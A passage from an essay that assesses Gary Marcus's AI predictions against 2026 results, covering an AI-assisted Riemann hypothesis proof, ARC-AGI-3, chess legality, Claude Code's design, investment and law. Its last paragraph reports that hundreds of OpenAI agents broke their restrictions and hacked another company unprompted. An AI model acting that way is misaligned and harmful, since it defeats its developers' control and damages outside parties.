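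1. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge had proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, some of them by outside programmers, accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

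They declared "full confidence" in the result. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran a separate check at the University of Waterloo. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but said it did not mean that AGI had arrived. Marcus noted that a brilliant mathematician had guided the AI through the whole process. The work also relied on Lean and Mathlib, which hundreds or thousands of people had spent years building and which have no equivalent in medicine, business or robotics. He compared the result to the chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with brute force that "didn't generalize to all that much else". He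 had been less sure in October, when OpenAI published a large batch of mathematical results. *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (Marcus, 2026) said that OpenAI's new system might be a real step toward AGI or just a clever use of Lean, and that the company had disclosed too little for anyone to tell.

One of Marcus's complaints about the Riemann proof is out of date. He had called the proof inelegant because it would fill 250,000 pages. Three days later Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, that passed the same kinds of check. His complaint that mathematicians had not yet learned anything general from the proof has lasted longer. Rubinstein's draft guide for human readers is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements it does not prove. The computer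 scientist Scott Aaronson thought mathematicians would probably need years to absorb the ideas.

Mowshowitz stresses how few people saw the proof coming. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected it around 2035, and as recently as July, in the 2040s. He begins his post with an argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. Yudkowsky says the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can test definitively. Marcus nearly agrees with him about which tasks these methods can handle, but thinks there are fairly few of them, while Yudkowsky thinks they include the most dangerous one, making better AI.

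The Deep Blue comparison is only half right. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes software and prose, so the model is clearly general in a way that Deep Blue was not. The method may still be narrow. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, noted that no AI result with a Lean certificate had yet needed to be retracted, while several without one had. This supports Marcus, because models can produce both extraordinary mathematics and false proofs, and the checker is the reliable way to tell them apart.

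### How often models still go wrong

Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured one kind of unreliability. They wrote 544 questions that are easy for people and gave them to 18 models. The five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question.

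Small error rates compound quickly. A model with a 97% chance of success on each independent try gets five in a row right only 86% of the time. An agent that takes hundreds of steps without a way to catch its mistakes would do much worse. But the researchers built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so error rates on it are probably higher than in everyday use. Misreading images caused 73% of the wrong answers.

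Results on ordinary office work are similar. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's overall capability index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Marcus was therefore right that the errors would continue. But models were always likely to keep making some mistakes, and nothing in that forecast suggested that a model would help prove the Riemann hypothesis fourteen months later.

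### AGI by 2027

In early December 2026, Marcus's forecast had less than four weeks left and looked likely to prove correct if "by 2027" means before 2027 begins. If it means by the end of 2027, almost 13 months remained.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has claimed that GPT-6 Astra is already AGI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but disputed Brockman's claim. He expected it to do best in domains where answers can be verified and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. By the essay's standard of matching any human expert, the results on METR's judgement tasks and Epoch's office work both count against Brockman's claim.

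Marcus's forecast looks much weaker on the longer reading. Aaronson wrote in November that many of the smartest people he knew expected AI to start improving itself, with drastic results, within 12 to 18 months. They may well be wrong, but it is hard to call a chance "remote" when so many informed people take it seriously. Forecasters had also just misjudged the date of the Riemann proof by about nine years.

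Marcus has also made a bet that tests this more precisely. In December 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, chose ten tasks for AI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the terms. If AI can do at least eight of the tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

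| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and answer questions about it; do the same with a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without hallucinations; learn almost any new video game within hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check |

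At these stakes, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. He wins if AI fails no more than two tasks, so AI must complete at least one of the book, the screenplay and the discovery with little or no human help. He could plausibly lose even if AI matched most experts.

In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had done any of the ten tasks. This was already doubtful for the video game task, since he was writing about a model that had just beaten human performance on most levels of ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzle games. The Riemann proof has since made the task of converting proofs look much closer too. It does not complete that task, because the bet requires success on 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and Alpöge and Claude were formalising their own argument. The proof also does not count as a discovery made with little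 human involvement.

The test in Marcus's statement also differs from the one in the bet. He and Brundage agreed that the judges should decide whether a task is feasible at modest cost, for example with $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. A task can count even if nobody has built a system for it, so the absence of a public success is weaker evidence than it may seem.

### Investors

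The essay presented the trouble with scaling as bad news for investors. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). It still made an operating loss of $567 million, and had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing, which is about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. In late November the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the financial system. It also said some share prices still looked "stretched" even after recent falls, according to Reuters's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026).

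Investors can lose money on a technology that works if they pay too much for it or if competition keeps prices low. Marcus made a similar point after the Riemann proof, writing that AI was still not profitable enough to justify the investment. On 20 November, the day Alpöge announced what Anthropic's model had helped him prove, the company's shares fell by 12% to 14%, according to a commenter on Aaronson's blog.

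## What became of the essay's recommendations for research and law

Marcus wanted researchers to work on world models, built-in knowledge and systems that combine several mechanisms. The most striking result on world models came a year later from OpenAI, one of the companies he had criticised.

### World models and chess

Marcus uses chess to explain what LLMs lack. An ordinary chess program tracks the position of every piece and chooses only from legal moves, so it never plays an illegal one unless it has a bug. An LLM has been trained on the rules and a great many games, but nothing forces it to keep track of the board, so it may just produce a move that looks plausible. In the opening, where thousands of recorded games follow the same path, a plausible move is nearly always legal. Later positions are usually new, so a model that has learned only what moves tend to look like should make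 more mistakes.

In *Game Arena*, Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) had each of ten leading models from February 2026 play 40 games against every other model. On each turn, a model received the position and all the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. It lost the game if it made four invalid attempts in a row. Invalid attempts, which included badly formatted moves, came mostly late in the games, and the weaker models made many more of them as a game went on.

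Newer models do better. ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a small independent leaderboard, records how often a model's first attempted move is legal.

| Model | Released | Games | Legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 204 | 86.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 118 | 99.6% |
| GPT-5, reasoning off | August 2025 | 54 | 91.2% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | August 2025 | 22 | 100% |
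| GPT-6 Astra, high reasoning | September 2026 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high reasoning | November 2026 | 11 | 98.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium reasoning | November 2026 | 13 | 99.8% |

Marcus's complaint that GPT-5 broke the rules of chess was true of the model with reasoning off, when about one first attempt in eleven was illegal. With reasoning on, the leaderboard shows no illegal attempts in 22 games. The 2026 models still occasionally attempt illegal moves. If errors are independent, a model whose first attempts are legal 99.5% of the time has about an 18% chance of attempting at least one illegal move in a 40-move game. At 98.2%, the chance is about half. Few club players attempt illegal moves that often, yet GPT-6 Astra's rating is well above that of Maia-1900, an engine that imitates good amateurs.

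GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct is an old model that does not reason before answering, but it broke the rules far less often than GPT-4, probably because of differences in training data. This suggests that plain text prediction can come close to mastering the rules, which Marcus seems to deny in the essay. But in both tests, the model is given the position on every turn, so neither test measures whether it could keep track of the board by itself.

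### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of something new, which chess can't show because so much about it is already online. The test consists of 135 small turn-based games with no instructions or stated goal. A player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning, then use that knowledge on harder levels. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize (2026), the nonprofit foundation behind the test, launched it on 25 March. At that time, people could solve every game, and the best AI scored 0.26%.

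The next models did little better. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and reasoning records and called the most common failure "true local effect, false world model", a description that closely fits Marcus's diagnosis. In one game, Opus learned within six moves that one control turned a container and another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two to paint the target picture. In other games, the models mistook the game for Tetris or Frogger.

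GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, and 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. In the second harness, at its highest reasoning setting, it needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the model wrote itself notes in a shorthand it had made up for each game. One of them reads:

`extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1`

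The numbers 8 and 10 stand for colours, and each colour marks a mechanism that can change length. The note is a three-step plan for Astra to extend the colour-8 mechanism to length 3, pull the colour-10 mechanism back to length 2, and then shorten the colour-8 mechanism to length 1. Other notes recorded the current state of the game and the coordinates of each control. A plan like this is useful only to a system that has worked out what the mechanisms do and in what order to move them.

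Marcus found it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that an OpenAI product was building symbolic world models. He had a point, since the spring models had failed because they lacked a coherent model of the game, and the one that succeeded wrote such a model down. But his essay had called for systems designed to have world models, and Astra appears to be an LLM. ARC Prize says when it gives models code tools, and it declared none for these two runs, so the model itself produced the notes as text.

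OpenAI has disclosed little about how Astra works, as Marcus complains, so it could have a new design. Its competitors would also have had to find that design quickly, since ARC Prize's *Results* lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 97.5% in October and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% in November. More likely, further training of LLMs produced the ability, at least for small games with fixed rules. If so, world models are important, as Marcus argues, but he was wrong about what it takes to get them.

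The notes may also be less important than they seem. The harness with OpenAI's memory features preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between turns, so Astra needed visible notes less, and it scored higher. It scored 96.7% in that harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none". The notes show that Astra can write down a symbolic model of a game, but not how much its success depends on doing so.

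Marcus's key question is how robust the ability is. Chess gives some reason for doubt, because the same model still tries an illegal move about once in 200 attempts, even though chess must have appeared many times in its training data. ARC Prize says its own games have predictable rules and fixed goals, and do not represent the complexity of the real world.

### Built-in knowledge

The case for building knowledge into machines comes from research on babies. Spelke and other psychologists found that babies a few months old look longer when one solid object seems to pass through another. They appear to expect objects to behave in certain ways before anyone could have taught them. Marcus's experiments suggested that seven-month-olds can pick up an abstract pattern in a string of syllables and recognise it in syllables they have never heard. Pinker has argued that children also come prepared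 to learn language. If people learn quickly because they start with the right assumptions, a machine with similar assumptions should need less data.

Many machine-learning researchers reply that hand-built knowledge helps at first but eventually loses to systems that learn from more data with more computing power. Both sides can find support in AlexNot, a program with no neural network, which Case and Danger present in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. They tested it on ARC-AGI-2, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-3. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a hidden change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

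AlexNot looks for a short program that turns each "before" grid into its "after" grid. It keeps many candidate programs at once, alters them, and favours those that are short and make few errors. Shortness matters because a program that merely listed the answers would fit the examples perfectly but fail on the next grid. Built-in pattern-matchers guide the search towards ideas such as movement, counting and "same or different", which Spelke and her colleague Katherine Kinzler include among the basic concepts that nearly all people share.

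AlexNot solved 13.33% of the public evaluation puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 each. Case and Danger also combined it with NVARC, the neural system that had won the previous year's contest. The combined system scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which they report is better than either system's score alone. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November, according to ARC Prize.

The AlexNot paper does not call for a return to purely symbolic AI. Its result is a good argument that built-in concepts make AI more efficient, but a weaker argument that AI needs them to become more capable. ARC puzzles rely only on basic concepts of the kind built into AlexNot, so the test should suit it unusually well, yet LLMs still score far higher. As far as anyone outside the companies knows, nobody built those concepts into the LLMs by hand. AlexNot's designers also knew what kind of puzzle it would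 face, though a variant recovers equations from noisy measurements in physics and biology, which suggests that the approach has some wider use.

Little of the industry's money has gone to the research Marcus recommended. The 2026 ARC contest offered just over $2 million in prizes for open-source solutions, neural or symbolic, a tiny sum compared with Anthropic's spending commitments.

### Is Claude Code neurosymbolic?

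The dispute over what counts as a hybrid is about commercial products. Some other systems are hybrids by any definition. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, a neural network suggests lines or points to add to a diagram, and a symbolic engine uses strict rules to work out what follows. The Riemann proof, which relied on Lean, had a similar division of labour.

The source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, leaked in the spring of 2026. In April, Marcus argued in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that the leak showed the agent to be neurosymbolic. He pointed to print.ts, a 3,167-line file that he described as largely one big set of if-then rules, with 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep. He believed Anthropic had written these rules because it could not trust an LLM to match patterns reliably. "Claude Code isn't better because of scaling," he wrote. "It's better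 because it is neurosymbolic." He thought investors should take note.

The obvious objection is that if-then rules are ordinary engineering, since any program that sends text to a model and handles the reply needs plenty of them. A sympathetic commenter on Marcus's post noted that OpenAI was already checking GPT-3's output for forbidden content by simple string matching. If that is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, the prediction that neurosymbolic AI will overtake pure scaling is too easy to satisfy.

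Marcus can answer that his opponents once rejected even this much. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) recalls that the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, speaking to a G7 audience in 2018, compared such hybrids to adding electricity to a petrol engine instead of building an electric car. Hinton said recent progress came from data, "not from people putting programs inside". Marcus also quotes François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, who says that an LLM with a code interpreter is "obviously" neurosymbolic. A code interpreter carries out part of the computation, so the term fits it better than it fits the rules in print.ts.

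Whatever the right label, the leak shows only that Claude Code contains a lot of rules. To find out whether the rules are why it works, someone would have to vary the software and the model one at a time. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to this experiment, though for a different harness.

In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, OpenAI complained that the standard harness made its models forget by discarding their private reasoning after every action and dropping the oldest part of the game record once it grew too long. When OpenAI turned on one setting that retained the reasoning and another that summarised old material instead of deleting it, the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before GPT-6 Astra, nearly tripled. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted general-purpose settings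 of this kind as fair, but not harnesses that people had designed for the test.

Many reports of the Astra launch compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses. Each comparison below changes only one thing. The public and semi-private games differ in difficulty, so scores on one set can't be substituted for scores on the other.

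| What changed | What stayed the same | Score before | Score after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness, semi-private games | 7.8% | 62.7% | 54.9 |
| Harness, from standard to OpenAI's memory features | GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning, semi-private games | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Harness, from standard to OpenAI's memory features | GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% | 25.0 |

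The new model added more than the new harness did, although the harness could not have helped Astra much more, because the score was already close to 100%. A specialised harness may add even more. TNW reports that Nvidia built one that took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, though the two results may not come from the same games. Harnesses tailored to particular games can also fail badly on others. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that, in a test with Duke University, one harness took Opus 4.6 to 97.1% on a game the harness was made for but left it at 0% on an unfamiliar one.

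These results give Marcus's claim about Claude Code only limited support. Software around a model can make an enormous difference, as he says. But OpenAI's two settings supply memory and contain no rules about the games, so the gain from them is not evidence for symbolic reasoning. The gain from Sol to Astra is not clear evidence for scaling either, because OpenAI may have changed much more than the amount of training.

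A better example for Marcus is a separate experiment in which Astra could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. It also wrote a script to check its predictions against what happened. The symbolic programs did some of the reasoning, which satisfies even a strict definition of neurosymbolic AI. Unlike the engine in AlphaGeometry, these programs were written by the network itself during the game. ARC Prize reports no score for this run in its account of Astra, and stresses that the human players had no such tools.

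### Law

Federal law covered little of the essay's list of harms. The clearest exception is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, before the essay appeared. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not cover political deepfakes. Copyright and computer-crime laws also apply to AI, but Congress wrote them long before LLMs, and the courts have largely had to decide whether training on copyrighted work is legal. Few if any comparable federal statutes target AI misinformation, "slop", harm to users' mental health or AI's energy use.

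Marcus was still asking for government rules in September 2026. In an interview on the 29th, the day technology executives met Trump to discuss AI, he argued that self-regulation was "not enough" for AI safety, according to PBS News' *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). Researchers and lawmakers were also calling for stronger safeguards. Trump replied that AI was transforming the economy and that the country must not lose its lead over China.

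By August, the main worry had shifted to AI systems that act against their developers' wishes. That month, Brangham and Norris's *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation* introduced an interview with Marcus by describing how hundreds of OpenAI's agents had broken their restrictions and hacked into another company without being told to. The essay's list includes cybercrime but not this risk. A law based on that list would have covered the incident only if its cybercrime rules also held companies responsible for break-ins that nobody had ordered.
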